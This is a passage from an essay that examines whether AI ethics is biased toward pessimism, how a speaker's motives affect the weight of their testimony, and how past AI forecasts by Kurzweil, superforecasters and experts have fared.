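Königs considers two defences of the bias. One draws on philosophers of science, who have suggested that individual faults can help a group, just as Bernard Mandeville argued in *The Fable of the Bees* that private vices can benefit society. Stubborn scientists, for example, may develop rival theories more thoroughly than open-minded ones would. Königs replies that this works because the scientists are stubborn about different theories, whereas AI ethicists are all under pressure to lean the same way.

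The other defence is that pessimistic ethicists balance an overly optimistic industry. Königs grants that the industry probably exaggerates, but he points out that regulators, trade unions and the public's fear of loss already push in the opposite direction. Two biases also cancel out only if they are about equally strong, and nobody can ensure that. Ethicists who wanted to be a counterweight would also lose the trust they need to act as impartial judges.

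Königs's description of the incentives is incomplete, though. *Empirical AI Ethics* (2025) reports the opposite complaint, that AI ethics often serves as public relations for companies, known as "ethics washing". An ethicist paid by a company has a reason to find problems the company can fix cheaply and to overlook any that would stop a product from going on sale.

His proposed reforms are modest because he thinks each of the three features is reasonable on its own. He wants authors to watch for the pressure to be negative, reviewers to examine alleged problems more strictly, and ethicists to work more with computer scientists and AI developers. He also mentions a "nuclear option", shrinking the field. Developers know things that philosophers don't, but they have a stake in the technology, so they aren't neutral checks. It would help more if ethicists who predict a harm gave it a date and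 a probability, as forecasters do, so that others could check their accuracy.

Even if Königs is right about AI ethics, his argument doesn't explain all the pessimism about AI. The researchers whom Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed mostly study how to build AI, not what is wrong with it, and many of them took the risk of extinction seriously. Königs himself thinks even a small chance of catastrophe from superintelligence is an important subject.

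### When does a motive matter?

Each side also tends to think it is the rational one. Johanna Ahola-Launonen argues, in Aalto University's summary of her paper, that both sides draw on reason and emotion. Optimism often has an advantage because institutions already treat it as the sensible view, so a speculative plan can seem realistic while an objection to it seems emotional. She adds that this depends on the setting. An optimist who sounds realistic to investors may sound naive in an ethics seminar, which would explain how Königs and the critics of Silicon Valley can both feel outnumbered. She recommends that people state their assumptions explicitly. This helps, but the two sides would still have to find out whose assumptions are true.

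People often have an interest in saying what is true, so a motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. A company that sells a measles vaccine profits when parents believe the vaccine works, and the vaccine does work. If someone gives an argument or publishes data, we can check the argument or data and ignore the motive.

Often, though, we can't check a claim and have to take someone's word for it. A motive then matters because it affects how likely the person would be to say the same thing if it were false. If they would be equally likely to say it either way, their word gives us no evidence. Suppose we think a claim about a new AI model has a 30% chance of being true. If the company's head would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, that endorsement should raise our estimate from 30% to only about 39%. If an independent tester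 would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true but only 10% of the time if it were false, the tester's endorsement should raise our estimate from 30% to about 79%.

Königs uses the same reasoning. He compares AI ethicists to a doctor who makes a diagnosis and then learns that he has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor should become less confident, but he hasn't learned that the patient has a different illness. Likewise, bias in AI ethics weakens the field's testimony that AI is bad but gives us no reason to think that AI is good.

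A warning about AI can be good advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. This weakens the case for trusting Amodei and Altman more because their warnings appear to go against their own interests. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and amplifies them. Asking Congress for a delay that would bind one's own company is better evidence of sincerity than a warning, because the delay could cost the company a lot of money.

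### Do people predict AI in their own lifetimes?

We can also look for bias in the predictions themselves. In the 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, studied colleagues who had predicted that people would soon upload their minds to computers. She compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn 70, and found that the two matched. Kevin Kelly later named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law: people predict that technology to save them from death will arrive just in time for them to benefit.

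Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). If the law were true, many people would predict that human-level AI will arrive just before their own expected death. Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 predictions, going back to 1950, with the predictors' life expectancies and found no such pattern.

More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when people made them. That is soon enough to be exciting, but far enough away that nobody will check for a long time. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed.

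This is good evidence against trusting a date just because an expert gives it, but weaker evidence that human-level AI is always 20 years away. The predictors chose to publish a date, and people who expect nothing to happen have less reason to do so. Most of the predictors also had few measurements of progress to use. Someone forecasting in 2026 can at least examine how quickly AI has been improving at particular tasks.

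### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil has made enough predictions for specific years that others can grade his accuracy. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes what the world would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010, Kurzweil reviewed 147 of the predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them, or 86%, to be correct or essentially correct.

Armstrong then asked volunteers to independently mark Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, one of which was that people would create most text by speaking to a computer. The volunteers judged about 42% true or weakly true and about 43% false or weakly false, and couldn't decide on the rest. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, volunteers rated more than half as plainly false.

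The gap between 86% and 42% is a good reason not to let forecasters grade their own predictions. But 42% isn't necessarily a bad score, because someone who is right about four surprising things in ten has told us a good deal. Anyone can be right nearly all the time by predicting that computers will get faster. Some of the failed predictions were just early. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions and even lovers, which was rare then but is common now.

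### Forecasters who expected too little

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems, because participants give probabilities for precisely defined events and other people score their accuracy. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%.

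The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

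Events that a good forecaster gives a 2.3% chance will sometimes happen, so one miss proves little. But the participants also underestimated AI's scores on several other tests. These mistakes were partly related, since anyone who underestimates the general pace of AI will get all such questions wrong. For the same reason, the participants may also have underestimated AI's progress in later years.

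People have made the opposite mistake at least as often about what AI would do outside tests:

| Prediction | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell (1958): a computer is world chess champion | By 1968 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon (1965): machines can do any work a person can do | By 1985 | Not yet |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2016): AI reads medical scans better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | By 2021 | American hospitals offered a record number of training places in 2025 |
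| Steinhardt's forecasters (2021): score on MATH | 12.7% in 2022 | 50.3% in 2022 |
| Superforecasters (2022): gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2035 | 2025 |

These cases are famous ones rather than a random sample, but they suggest that the kind of question matters more than the forecaster's attitude. Recent forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would do well on tests with clear answers, while some well-known predictions that it would take over whole jobs have been much too early. Besides reading scans, a radiologist talks to patients and other doctors, and hospitals must satisfy regulators and insurers before replacing a radiologist with a machine.

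Interests don't explain the pattern well. The superforecasters had little to gain from slow progress, and Hinton's career depended on understanding AI, not on whether radiology courses closed. The tournament's participants also weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated how quickly carbon capture and clean hydrogen would improve.

These records can't settle the argument about catastrophe either. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. When the institute later checked participants' short-term forecasts, it found that those most worried about extinction hadn't predicted the previous three years noticeably better or worse than those least worried.
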